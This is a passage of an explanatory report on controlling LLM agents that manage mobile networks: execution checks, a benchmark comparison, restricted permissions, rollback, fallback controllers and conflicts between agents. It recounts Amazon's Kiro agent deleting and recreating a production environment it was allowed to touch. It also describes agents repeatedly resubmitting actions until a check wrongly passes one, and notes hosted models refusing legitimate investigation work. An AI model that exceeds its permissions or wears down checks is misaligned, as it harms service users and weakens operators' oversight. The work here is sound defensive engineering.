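A fixed age limit for readings is simple but crude. The van needs an SINR of about 15 dB, so a reading of 16 dB, which leaves a margin of only about 1 dB, should expire sooner than a reading of 20 dB. Any reading should also expire sooner if the van is moving.

Shraga and colleagues combine these two considerations in one formula:

time limit = distance from the threshold / average recent change per step

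With a margin of 5 dB and an SINR that has lately changed by 0.5 dB a second, the limit is 10 s, and a command that takes 8 s may go ahead. If the SINR has been changing by 2.5 dB a second, the limit is 2 s and the command has to wait. (These rates of change are assumptions.)

In the five simulations, this rule reduced the share of expired approvals from 3.4–24.7% to 0–1.8%. In the network of connected devices, no expired approvals got through and the system's performance score stayed at −960, the same as without any check. A fixed age limit lowered the score to −1,200 because it blocked approvals that were still valid. Shraga and colleagues compared the scores only in this network, so the rule may lower performance in other networks.

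The formula also gives only an estimate, because it assumes that the near future will resemble the recent past. A lorry parking in front of a van would break that assumption. An operator could use the formula to discard old approvals early and still have the tool take a new reading before it acts.

Models seem to be bad at using the time of a reading to decide whether to read again, although leaving that decision to them would be simpler. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, gave 18 models conversations in which time had passed since the last tool call. Each model had to either call the tool again or answer from the old data, and was scored against people's judgments of which was better. Even with a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%, and guessing would score 50%.

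A general reminder to consider the elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped some of the stronger reasoning models, and further training greatly improved the small models that Cheng and colleagues tried it on. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But ordinary software can easily subtract one time from another, so there is little reason to leave it to a model.

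### Six hundred decisions about whether to act

Lu and colleagues tested their checks on WirelessOptBench, a benchmark they published with the agent in August 2026. It takes 200 tasks from each of the three levels of WirelessBench and keeps the questions and answers but adds five kinds of fault to the data, with 120 cases of each: altered names or units, old or out-of-order readings, unavailable sources, conflicting sources, and mixtures of these. Applying the action is right in 200 cases, holding in 100, retrying in 100 and escalating in 200. Abstaining is never the right answer, so the benchmark doesn't test when an agent should abstain.

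The comparison includes three other methods: a single prompt, an earlier agent called WirelessAgent++ with the rules for acting added, and a method that follows CRITIC, in which the model uses tools to check and revise its own answer. All the methods had the same data and written rules.

The unsafe-apply rate is how often, across all 600 cases, the method acted when something should have stopped it, such as an old reading or an unworkable plan. Safe-apply recall is how often, across the 200 cases suitable for action, the method acted with a complete and workable plan. Recall shows whether a method is too cautious, since one that never acted would have an unsafe-apply rate of zero but also a recall of zero. Each entry below gives the unsafe-apply rate first and the recall second.

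| Method | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 49.0% / 25.5% | 47.5% / 22.0% | 88.7% / 17.0% |
| WirelessAgent++ with rules | 49.0% / 14.5% | 36.3% / 17.0% | 82.2% / 12.0% |
| CRITIC style | 18.7% / 18.5% | 30.0% / 19.0% | 88.5% / 16.5% |
| WirelessOpsAgent | 7.8% / 72.5% | 17.2% / 48.0% | 10.3% / 66.0% |

GPT-5.4-mini's drop in unsafe rate, from 18.7% to 7.8%, is a fairer measure of what the checks add to a reasonably careful method than Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Sonnet's rate fell further, from 82.2% with the safest of the other methods to 10.3% with the checks, but 82.2% is a very weak baseline. A program that ignored the data and always acted would be unsafe in the 400 cases that call for waiting or escalation, which is 67%, plus any cases where its plan was bad.

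Inside WirelessOpsAgent, Claude initially proposed to act in 357 of the 400 cases that called for waiting or escalation. After the checks and repairs, none of the three models acted in any of these cases. This is the best result in the paper because the model had the written rules from the start, and the improvement came from enforcing them outside the model rather than from making the model more careful.

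The remaining unsafe actions all occurred in the 200 cases where acting was the right choice. Claude acted in 194 of them and was too cautious in only six, but 62 of its 194 actions still scored as unsafe. Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, acted in 199, and 103 of those actions scored as unsafe. That is more than half of the actions it took, even though its unsafe-apply rate was only 17.2%. An execution check can confirm that the data are current, but a weak model may still make a bad plan from them.

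Some of the actions counted as unsafe were probably safe. The 39 scoring mistakes mentioned earlier, all with GPT-5.4-mini, came from treating harmless disagreements between sources as serious ones. They produced an unsafe-apply rate of 0.325 (39 of 120) in the cases with conflicting sources. Without those cases, WirelessOpsAgent took 8 unsafe actions in 480 cases and the CRITIC-style method took 89. The mistakes also lowered GPT-5.4-mini's recall, which would be 92% instead of 72.5% if all 39 actions were safe. For Qwen3-8B, the same kind of mistake could explain at most 40 of the 103 unsafe actions, because there were only 40 such cases.

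A bigger reservation is that the benchmark uses rules to determine the correct answers, and WirelessOpsAgent applies nearly the same rules in the same order. Its choice of the benchmark's preferred outcome in 97 to 98% of cases shows that it follows the rules reliably, but not that the rules are good. An experienced engineer might hold in some cases where the benchmark's rules require escalation, and no engineers' decisions were available for comparison.

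The mix of cases is also artificial, since the agent should stop in two-thirds of them. If a live network produced 500 proposals a day and bad data affected 10 of them, the checks would stop about 15 good actions a day as well as the 10 bad ones. This assumes that they would needlessly block 3% of the good proposals, as they did with Claude. Staff who see more false alarms than real ones may start to override them without investigating. The rate of needless blocks might be lower on a live network, where most data have no faults to repair, but nobody has yet measured it there.

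### What each component contributes

WirelessOpsAgent has three main components. An integrity monitor runs the five tests, a repair component fixes what it can, and an action governor turns the results into one of the five outcomes. Lu and colleagues removed them in turn and repeated the 600 cases with GPT-5.4-mini:

| Version | Unsafe-apply rate | Safe-apply recall |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 7.8% | 72.5% |
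| Without the monitor | 68.8% | 71.5% |
| Without the governor | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| Without the conflict and age tests | 35.5% | 72.5% |
| Without repair | 23.0% | 24.5% |
| Without standard names and units | 15.7% | 72.5% |
| Monitor only | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Removing either the monitor or the governor raises the unsafe-apply rate to about 69%, roughly the rate for a program that always acts. The governor needs the monitor to find faults, and the monitor can't stop a command without the governor. Some commercial systems display a warning next to a proposed action but leave the action enabled. This result suggests that such warnings do little to prevent unsafe actions when a model reads them.

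The conflict and age tests provide much of the protection. Removing them while still checking names, units and sources adds 166 unsafe actions.

The version with only the monitor chose the right outcome almost every time, but 150 of its 200 actions were unsafe. Acting was right in 200 cases, so it seems to have acted when it should, but often with a faulty plan. Repair roughly triples the recall because it rebuilds the plan's figures from valid readings. A buyer who asks only how often a system blocks bad data would miss this difference.

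### Recent readings that are wrong

All five tests rely on the labels attached to the data. Lu and colleagues assume that the reported times and sources are correct, but a faulty counter can send false values with correct labels. For example, the crashed program that reported zero phones in the busy cell C would have passed every test, because its readings were recent, in the right unit and from the right source, and no second source contradicted them.

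In *CrossCheck*, Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues (2026) studied every major outage over five years in the network that links a large cloud provider's data centres. More than a third started with false input to the software that controls the routes. In one case, a program mapped the network before all the routers had replied, so the map lacked about a third of the capacity. The control software found the best routes on that map but couldn't fit all the traffic onto them, which caused congestion. The map had passed simple plausibility checks because it wasn't empty and showed some capacity in every region.

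CrossCheck looks for such errors by comparing measurements that should agree. The amount of data one router sends into a cable should equal the amount the router at the other end receives, and in practice the two counts differed by less than 4% on 95% of links. The total entering a router should also equal the total leaving it, so if 200 units enter and 120 leave on the other cables, the last cable must be carrying 80, whatever its own counter shows. The system takes a vote among these estimates so that one broken counter can't determine the result.

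Krentsel and colleagues ran CrossCheck alongside the live network for four weeks without letting it intervene. It detected the one known case of false input and raised no false alarms. One detection is little evidence, but in simulations CrossCheck also caught every case in which the traffic figures were wrong by 5% or more.

A radio network offers fewer such comparisons. The core network, for example, counts the data it delivers to each cell, and a cell with no phones should receive almost none. An agent that compared this count with the reported number of phones would have had reason to escalate before it switched off cell C. A phone's SINR is harder to verify because only the phone measures it. The closest substitute for a second measurement is the share of blocks that arrive damaged.

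## Limiting what the agent can change and undoing its mistakes

An execution check will sometimes pass a bad command because the readings behind it were false or nobody had written a rule against it. Operators therefore also need to limit the damage a command can do and be able to reverse it. Software outside the model has to enforce these limits, because in 2026 agents crossed boundaries while pursuing goals people had assigned them.

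### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, stopped working in a region of mainland China. The Financial Times and Amazon disagree about the cause.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a newspaper report based on accounts from four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make certain changes. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon's cloud division treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineers who used them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, as they normally would have. A senior employee told the newspaper that there had been at least two such outages, both small "but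 entirely foreseeable".

Amazon blames the outage on user error, a misconfigured role, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It says the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer enquired about it. It calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder reports a narrower denial from Amazon, that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. It also reports Amazon's statement that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

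The two sides mostly disagree about what to call the cause. Amazon calls the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, but it doesn't deny in these statements that Kiro made the change. In both accounts, the role permitted a deletion that nobody had intended to allow.

Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to production, the systems that customers use. The Stack reports that the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. A reviewer might well have stopped the deletion, but review does not reduce the permissions of a role that is too broad.

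The argument resumed in March 2026 over another series of incidents. Fortune (2026) reports that internal Amazon documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but that the reference disappeared before the meeting where staff were to discuss the incidents. Amazon says only one of these incidents involved AI and that AI was not the cause.

### A separate account with few permissions

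To illustrate the procedure, suppose an agent saves energy at night by lowering the transmit power of 300 cells, which normally transmit at 46 dBm. (All figures about this agent are assumptions.) The agent should have its own account, so that it can't inherit an engineer's permissions as Kiro did.

Cui, Xing and Zhang (2026), in *A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop*, propose limiting what agents can change through the access rules of NETCONF, the configuration protocol. Each agent becomes a separate user. A rule names a part of the configuration or an operation, lists the kinds of access it covers (create, read, update, delete or execute), and permits or denies them. The energy agent would get one rule that lets it update the transmit power of its 300 cells. If the agent tried to delete and recreate a cell's configuration, the equipment would reject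 the request.

The standard for these rules, which Bierman and Bjorklund (2018) set out in *RFC 8341*, has several traps:

- If no rule matches, the equipment denies changes to the configuration but permits reading and most operations. A supplier's own "restart" command could therefore be open to the agent. It is safer to end the agent's rule list with a rule that denies everything else.
- The equipment uses the first rule that matches. If the agent also belongs to a group for engineers, and that group's broad permission comes first, the agent's own restrictions have no effect.
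- A path that names "cell" without saying which one covers every cell.
- A special recovery session bypasses all the rules, so an agent should never have access to one.

The equipment also counts the changes it refuses. A sudden rise in this count could be an early sign that the agent is trying to do something outside its task.

A separate identity also lets staff trace what the agent has done. In Fierce Network's *NGMN*, two managers from the Next Generation Mobile Networks Alliance, an industry body, say that separate identities are optional in a trial with one agent but necessary in a live network with several.

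Permissions stop the agent from accessing anything outside its task, but it can still choose a harmful value for a setting it is allowed to change, because permission rules have no field for the setting's value.

### Limits on values and speed

The tool that changes the power should therefore enforce its own limits. For the energy agent, it could set a minimum of 43 dBm to catch unit errors, and a maximum step of 1 dB every 15 minutes to slow the agent down if it keeps correcting in the wrong direction. It could also allow no more than five cells to change at the same time, so that staff have time to notice a mistake before it reaches all 300 cells.

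The tool should also count changes over a longer period. Five cells every 15 minutes is 20 cells an hour, so the agent could still lower all 300 by 1 dB in 15 hours without breaking any of these limits. A cap of 100 cells a night would prevent this.

Fixed limits miss values that are harmful only in certain circumstances. A cell may run safely at 43 dBm on most nights, but not when its neighbour is off for repairs. Setting a minimum power high enough for every night would save little energy, so the operator also needs checks that take the rest of the network into account.

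### Schema checks, Batfish and repeated attempts

The simplest check compares the command with a schema, a formal description of the settings a device accepts. Network equipment commonly uses schemas written in a language called YANG. The check catches misspelt fields, missing values and numbers outside the range the maker allows. Cui and colleagues would require every configuration from a language model to pass this check before a person sees it.

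A valid command can still be harmful. Suppose the device expects power in tenths of a dBm and accepts any value from 0 to 500. If an agent wants 46 dBm and writes 46, the command passes the schema check but requests only 4.6 dBm. The tool's limit of 43 dBm would catch this particular mistake.

Configuration verifiers examine what a change would do. The best known is Batfish, an open-source program that reads the configuration files of routers and firewalls, calculates how they would forward traffic, and checks, for example, whether every base station can still reach the core network. It can find a route that a new firewall rule would block, even if every line of the rule is valid. But Batfish models routing and filtering, not radio coverage, so it can't determine whether a transmit power of 43 dBm is enough.

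Bilal and colleagues point out that even a sound verifier guarantees only the properties it checks, within its model of the network. The guarantee doesn't cover old data, faults in the verifier, equipment that fails to carry out the command, or anything the model leaves out.

Some checks are statistical. For example, a program might run a few random simulations of a change and approve it if the results look good. Repeated attempts weaken such a check. If it wrongly approves a harmful action with probability α, and the agent submits k different harmful actions until one passes, then

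chance that a harmful action passes = 1 − (1 − α)^k

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, calculate how repeated attempts raise the chance that a check wrongly approves at least one unsafe action. If the error rate per attempt is α = 5%, the chance is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after 50. This can happen without bad intent, because agents routinely try again after a rejection. The calculation assumes that the check's errors are independent. If they all have the same cause, further attempts add little or no risk.

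This is a problem for designs that help the agent try again. Cui and colleagues, for instance, recommend returning an explanation and hints after each rejection. Such feedback is useful when a field name is wrong, but the operator should cap the number of attempts. Wan and colleagues recommend a more thorough remedy. The checking software first calculates the whole set of safe actions, without using anything the agent supplies, and then accepts only actions from that set, so the number of attempts no longer matters.

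They also prove a limit that applies to any check. If two situations look identical to the check but require different decisions, its chance of wrongly approving in one plus its chance of wrongly refusing in the other must be at least 1. Cell C was busy, but its crashed counter reported zero phones, so it looked the same to the check as an empty cell. A check that approves switching off the busy cell at most 1% of the time must refuse to switch off the empty one at least 99% of the time. The check needs another measurement, such as the core network's count of data sent to the cell, because better software can't distinguish the two cells using identical data.

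### A trial in a digital twin

A digital twin is a simulation kept in step with a real network. *Network Digital Twin for 6G and Beyond* (2025) describes a twin of the radio network that continuously receives measurements from base stations, phones and the links between them. An agent can try a setting in the twin before using it on the real network, and software compares the result with the service targets. For the energy agent, the twin could estimate how many phones would lose their signal at 43 dBm while a neighbouring cell is off, the kind of case that fixed limits miss.

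A digital twin can be wrong because its map lacks a new building, or because the real network has changed since the last update. It also inherits errors from false telemetry. If the telemetry falsely reports that cell C is serving no phones, the twin will show that switching the cell off harms nobody.

Twins can be misleading even when most of their figures are accurate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) warns that small errors accumulate over a series of decisions, and that a controller may learn to exploit features that exist only in the simulation. An agent that picks the best of many simulated settings also tends to pick one whose benefit the twin overestimates. Suppose none of 100 settings saves any energy, but the twin's estimate of each saving has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best of the 100 will typically appear to save about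 5%. The operator should test the chosen setting again, preferably in a second simulation with different assumptions.

A twin therefore has to be tested on the decision it supports. In *Toward Trustworthy Digital Twins in AI Agent-based Wireless Network Optimization* (2025), researchers collected 36 hours of data from a wireless test network and built 100 twins of varying quality. They trained an agent in each twin and ran all 100 agents on the real network. Their measure of mismatch, designed around the agent's task, reliably predicted how well each agent performed. This is good evidence for judging twins by task, but it comes from one test network and from the people who devised the measure.

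*How to Bridge the Sim-to-Real Gap in Digital Twin-Aided Telecommunication Networks* (Ruah, Sifaou and colleagues, 2025) reviews two ways to reduce the problems caused by differences between a digital twin and the real network: adjusting the twin with real measurements, and training AI models to tolerate the errors that remain.

The twin can also fail or fall behind. When this happens, the system in *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026) continues on live data alone. This keeps the control loop running, but it removes a safety check when the network may be behaving unusually. If an operator relies on the twin to approve risky changes, those changes should stop until the twin is working again.

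### A trial on a few cells

The next trial takes place on the real network. The operator lets the agent change five cells and compares them with five similar cells left unchanged, because traffic and weather could otherwise hide or imitate the effect of the agent's changes. The trial has to last longer than it takes to detect harm, which can be a full day for radio coverage.

This trial finds problems that the twin misses because its designers didn't know about them, such as a building missing from the map or a bug in the base station's software. It often misses rare problems. If the five cells serve 2,000 phones and the change disconnects one phone in 10,000, there is an 82% chance (0.9999^2000) that none of the 2,000 will be disconnected.

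A small trial also misses problems that appear only when many cells change together. Suppose a phone on the boundary between two cells needs a signal of at least −110 dBm, and receives −108 dBm from cell A and −109 dBm from cell B. In the trial, cell A lowers its power by 3 dB, and the phone receives −111 dBm from it. The phone stays connected by moving to cell B, whose power the trial did not change. When the operator extends the change to cell B, that cell's signal falls to −112 dBm, and the phone has no usable cell.

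The operator should therefore widen the release in stages, for instance from five cells to 50 and then 300. An early stage should include a group of adjacent cells, since a release to scattered cells doesn't test this effect.

### Automatic rollback

If a trial goes badly, the equipment should return to its last known good configuration without waiting for the agent. NETCONF does this with a confirmed commit. The equipment applies a change provisionally and restores the earlier configuration unless a second command confirms the change within a set time, ten minutes by default. It also does so if it restarts before confirmation or, normally, if the connection used to send the change breaks. As Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* explains, the main benefit is that the equipment will undo even a change that cuts off access to it.

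The name is confusing because "confirmed" here means "still to be confirmed". A proposed correction in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2013) clarifies this and warns that the mechanism cannot revert a change once the confirmation has succeeded. Each further provisional change also restarts the timer, so an agent that makes one every nine minutes could postpone the rollback indefinitely.

A separate program, using different measurements, should decide whether to confirm the agent's changes. After switching off cell C, the agent would have read zero phones, concluded that nothing was wrong and confirmed its own change. For the energy agent, the separate program could add up the phones connected to each changed cell and its neighbours, and withhold confirmation if the total falls by more than 2%. The total falls when phones lose their signal, even though those phones can't report the problem.

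NETCONF lets a separate program confirm a change over its own connection if the original change carries an identifier for this purpose. If the agent's connection then breaks, the equipment waits for the timer to run out instead of reverting immediately.

Ten minutes is long enough to notice that a router is unreachable, but it may be too short to detect damage to radio coverage at three in the morning. The operator can set a longer timer or save the old configuration and have monitoring software restore it later. But if an engineer repairs a neighbouring setting at noon and the software restores the entire morning configuration at one o'clock, the repair is lost. The software should therefore restore only the settings the agent changed.

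Rollback can't help someone who was unable to make an emergency call during those ten minutes, and it can't recover leaked data. The AT&T outage also showed that service may take many hours to return after staff have reversed the change. If an action could cause harm that nobody can undo, being able to roll back the action isn't enough reason to let an agent take it.

### A simple controller that takes over

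The last safeguard is a simple controller that can run the system when the agent fails or proposes a dangerous action. The computer scientist Lui Sha called this arrangement Simplex. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple and safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

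Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting programs. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program always sorts correctly but can't prove this for a much faster one. They allow the fast program only to rearrange the items, not to add, remove or alter any. They then check that its output is in order, which is quick and easy. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow one does the work, so the result is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

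Control is harder, because often nobody can tell whether a command is the right one. It is easier to check whether the simple controller could still recover the system after the command. The monitor rejects commands that fail this check and allows the rest, even though they may be wrong. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a backup based on the older 747's. While the sophisticated controller is flying the aircraft, it should stay within the conditions that the backup can handle.

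For the energy agent, the simple controller could be a program that returns every cell to 46 dBm. Suppose the program can raise power by only 1 dB a minute without disrupting neighbouring cells, and the operator wants normal coverage within two minutes of a nearby fault. The agent must then keep every cell at 44 dBm or higher, so the earlier limit of 43 dBm was too low. Calculating the limit from the required recovery time is better than choosing a value that looks reasonable.

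The simple controller doesn't need to match the agent's performance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The learned controller proposes actions, but its power to act depends on the monitor. Returning to 46 dBm saves no energy, but that is acceptable for a few hours.

The backup needs to work differently from the agent, so a second language model would be a poor backup for the first. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copies of a component can share the same design faults, and *GURU* (2026) describes the nuclear industry's concern about software faults common to every identical copy.

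According to Sha, engineers have to verify that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple controller, that the simple controller runs in time, and that it works despite the faults they have planned for. If the agent's account can change the monitor's thresholds, the system fails the first requirement.

Simplex also depends on knowing which states are recoverable. Aircraft designers can calculate these states from well-understood physics. Mobile network operators have no equally reliable equations for how millions of phones will react, as AT&T discovered when the phones on its network all tried to register again at once. Simplex is therefore more convincing for an agent that controls a single setting with a known safe value, such as transmit power, than for one that can reconfigure the core network.

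### When the model is unavailable

The simple controller also has to take over when there is no model to consult. This can happen in several ways.

An agent can lose access to a hosted model because the provider has an outage or because the operator runs out of tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. For example, an agent that handles 500 requests a day at 40,000 tokens each would use 20 million tokens a day. If the operator's budget is 600 million tokens a month, a major incident that produces ten times as many requests would use it up in three days. The managers interviewed in Fierce Network's article on NGMN observe that an engineer can stop using AI for the rest of the month, but an agent responsible for keeping a service running may disrupt it by stopping.

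Bilal and colleagues treat budgets as a safeguard against agents that keep calling tools without making progress, so removing the budget isn't a good answer. They also warn that a budget stops an agent only if each pass through the loop counts towards it. An agent that keeps producing empty plans makes no tool calls, so a limit on tool calls would never stop it. A practical arrangement is to reserve some tokens for incidents, set a time limit, and hand control to the simple controller when either the reserved tokens or the time runs out.

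A hosted model may also change or refuse to help, and TM Forum tells operators to plan for both. When Hugging Face staff investigated the July 2026 attack, some commercial models refused to analyse the attackers' commands because the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish the investigation from an attack. The staff used a model running on their own computers instead.

If a provider updates the model, the operator should repeat its tests before giving the new version write access. The limits outside the model can stay as they are. Wan and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the bound on safety violations holds whichever model makes the proposals, even if the model changes during a run. The main conditions are that the agent can reach the equipment only through the checking software, that this software works out the safe actions independently, and that the simple fallback controller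 is safe. The new model may still do the job worse, for example by making so many unacceptable proposals that the fallback controller is nearly always in charge.

If an agent that repairs the core network also reaches its model through that network, it loses access to the model when the network fails and needs repair. The operator can provide a separate connection, preferably through another company's network, or keep a smaller model on site. Since some small models performed very badly in earlier tests, the local model should have narrower permissions unless it has passed the same tests.

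In each of these cases, the model might stop halfway through a task. Suppose an agent moves the phones off a cell, restarts it and moves them back. If the model stops after the first step, the cell stays empty and its neighbours stay crowded. The connection to the equipment may still be open, so a rollback triggered by a lost connection won't start. The harness should therefore store the whole plan, including how to undo each step, before the first command runs. It also needs a timer that checks that the model is still completing decisions, because a program waiting for an answer can appear to be working normally. When the model returns, the harness should discard any waiting commands and start again from fresh readings.

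### Evidence for wider authority

An agent should begin in shadow operation, where it receives live data and records what it would do but has no write access. The operator can then let it make a narrow range of changes and later a wider one. TM Forum adds that an agent has failed if it reaches its goal by an unauthorised route, even if the result looks good, so such cases count as failures in the record.

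For the energy agent, the stages could look like this:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to move on | What the evidence leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Record its proposals | Several thousand proposals, with engineers judging a sample and every one that differs from what staff did | How the network would have reacted |
| Narrow | Lower five cells by up to 1 dB | Several months without a harmful change, and successful drills of the rollback and the simple controller | Effects that appear only when many cells change |
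| Wider | Lower 50 cells, then 300, by up to 2 dB | Separate results for holidays, storms and faults in neighbouring cells | Other tools, other regions and later versions of the model |

The 3/n limit on what a test set can establish also applies to live changes. After n independent changes with none harmful, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful changes is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 changes with none harmful. If one is harmful, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the operator needs about 47,000 changes in total. Even an agent that meets the target can fail this test, since one with a true rate of 1 in 30,000 has only a 37% chance of making 30,000 changes without a harmful one.

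At the narrow stage, the agent changes five cells a night, so 30,000 changes would take more than 16 years. After 100 nights it has made 500 changes, and the bound has fallen only to 0.6%. That can be low enough to keep changing five cells a night, because a wrong change would weaken the signal of at most a few thousand phones until it is rolled back. The same bound would be much harder to accept for an agent that could shut down a whole city's network.

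At 300 cells a night, the agent makes 30,000 changes in 100 nights, but these changes are not independent. The same model makes them from the same prompt, often with data from the same server. The base stations run the same software, so a fault in it can affect all of them at once. Neighbouring cells share traffic and interference, and each change alters the conditions for the next. If the telemetry server worked on all 100 nights, the 30,000 successes are no evidence of what the agent does when the server fails.

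A common approximation from survey statistics shows how much this matters:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of changes in each group, which is the 300 made each night, and ρ measures how strongly the outcomes within a group are correlated, from 0 for independent changes to 1 for changes that always succeed or fail together. With ρ at 0.1, the 30,000 changes give as much evidence as about 970 independent ones, and the bound is about 0.3%, or 1 in 320. With ρ at 1, they give as much evidence as 100, one for each night, and the bound is 3%. The operator can't estimate ρ from a record with no failures, so has to assume a value. The cautious choice is 1, which means counting nights instead of changes.

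An operator learns more from testing an agent under new conditions, such as deliberately stopping the telemetry server during a trial on five cells, than from another month of uneventful nights. Bilal and colleagues find that published evidence is fairly strong for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete for agents that change configurations. Until that evidence improves, the argument for giving an agent wider authority will have to rest mainly on how little harm its permissions allow, with its record of success as supporting evidence.

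## Running several agents on one network

An agent that passed every test when tested alone can still do harm when another agent controls the same cells. Operators are likely to run several agents, because O-RAN lets them buy control applications from different companies. O-RAN's specifications require these applications to be trained and validated offline, but Cinemre (2025) warns that the applications' actions can still conflict as network conditions change.

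### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

The O-RAN Alliance distinguishes three types of conflict, which *Detection and mitigation of indirect conflicts between xApps* (2023) summarises.

In a direct conflict, two agents change the same setting. For example, one raises a cell's transmit power to increase data rates and another lowers it to save energy.

In an indirect conflict, two agents change different settings that affect the same outcome. Suppose one agent tilts cell A's antenna upwards so that its signal reaches further, while another makes phones hand over to cell A earlier. Cell A could serve the phones added by either change alone, but not those added by both together.

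In an implicit conflict, the agents control different settings and have different goals, but one interferes with the other in a way that isn't obvious. Suppose one agent raises the handover margin to reduce the number of handovers, and another guarantees a data rate for video users. Phones then stay longer on a weakening signal, so video users need more resource blocks for the same rate, and the second agent takes those blocks from everyone else. Comparing the two agents' lists of settings wouldn't reveal this conflict, so operators may discover it only once both agents are running.

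Researchers define these terms differently. *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (2026) calls a conflict indirect when one setting depends on another, for example when switching off a radio makes its transmit power irrelevant. If a product claims to detect indirect conflicts, a buyer should ask which definition it uses.

Some conflicts between agents need no intervention. *Understanding Conflict and Compatibility Conditions for Agents in AI-RAN* (2026) describes one agent that requests more resource blocks when throughput is below its target, and another that requests fewer when throughput is above its target. With assumed targets of 20 Mbit/s for the first and 25 Mbit/s for the second, neither agent requests a change when throughput is between those values. If the targets are swapped, at least one agent always requests a change. The paper calls such agents incompatible and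 proposes arbitrating only between them.

### A cell that keeps switching off and on

Suppose cells A, B and C have equal capacity. An energy-saving agent switches off any cell with a load below 25%. A load-balancing agent switches a sleeping cell back on when its neighbours' average load exceeds 65%. Each agent acts every ten minutes, five minutes apart. (All loads and thresholds are assumptions.)

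| Time | Cell A | Cell B | Cell C | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20:00 | 20% | 60% | 60% | Energy agent switches A off |
| 20:05 | Off | 70% | 70% | Balancing agent switches A on |
| 20:10 | 20% | 60% | 60% | Energy agent switches A off |
| 20:15 | Off | 70% | 70% | Balancing agent switches A on |

At these loads, the two agents oscillate because every state of cell A breaks one of their rules. Both have current data and follow their rules correctly, unlike a single agent that oscillates because its reports are out of date.

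If cell A serves 100 phones, switching it on or off 12 times an hour causes 1,200 handovers, and some of those will fail. A log that scored each agent separately would show only successes, because the energy agent switched off a quiet cell six times and the balancing agent relieved two busy cells six times. To find the problem, software has to count how often one agent reverses another's change.

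### The cost of waiting

The operator could require an hour's wait after every switch. Cell A would then go off at 20:00, come back at 21:05 and go off again at 22:10, which cuts the handovers to about 90 an hour. The agents still disagree, but traffic may well have changed by the time either can act again. But if a concert ends at 20:10 and the neighbouring cells fill up, cell A can't take any of their traffic until 21:05.

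A safer version lets a sleeping cell return at any time but makes it stay on for an hour afterwards, which wastes some energy. *A Practical AI-Driven Strategy for Cell On/Off Switching under Adaptable QoS Constraints* (2026) estimates from an operator's data that switching off a 5G cell saves 133 Wh every 15 minutes. An unnecessary hour wastes 532 Wh, or about 11 cents' worth of electricity at an assumed €0.20 per kWh. If 1,000 cells each stayed on for one unnecessary hour a night, the electricity would cost about €106 a night. That is a small price for avoiding congestion. At these loads, however, cell A would be off for only five minutes in every 70, so the operator might as well leave it on.

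### The cost of a shared objective

The two agents could instead minimise the same score, in which each active cell adds one point and each percentage point of load above 65% in any cell adds 0.2 points. With cell A on, the score is 3. With it off, the score is 2 + 0.2 × (5 + 5) = 4, so both agents leave it on. By 23:00 the loads have fallen to 10%, 50% and 50%. Switching cell A off would then raise its neighbours only to 55% and lower the score to 2, so both agents accept the change.

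This removes the cycle, but someone has to decide how much congestion an hour of saved energy is worth. If each percentage point added 0.05 instead of 0.2, the score at 20:00 with cell A off would be 2.5, and cell A would stay off all evening while its neighbours ran at 70%. An alarm for repeated switching would not reveal this bad choice, because the cell would stay off. The energy agent also has to predict the neighbours' loads before it acts, and its prediction may be wrong.

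Kryszkiewicz, Kułacz and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale wireless network management via Open-RAN Tandem Apps*, combine a shared goal with a waiting time. An xApp switches cells using two load thresholds. After each switch, it blocks further changes to that cell and its neighbours for a fixed period. An rApp adjusts the thresholds to keep outage, the share of users who get less throughput than they requested, within a range set by the operator. If any cell has changed state twice in a short time, the rApp also makes switching less frequent.

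Kryszkiewicz and colleagues simulated 60 cells for three days, using network and traffic data from Deutsche Telekom. Letting outage rise from 9.3% to 13.1% cut power consumption by 28%, from 44.1 to 31.8 kW. At the start, the system switched off too many cells, about 80% of those it was allowed to, before the rApp corrected the thresholds. They used simple rules instead of AI so that operators could explain each decision. They expect both applications to come from one supplier, because O-RAN gives applications no access to each other's objectives. A shared objective may therefore reduce the choice of suppliers that O-RAN was meant to give operators.

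### Two agents on a test network

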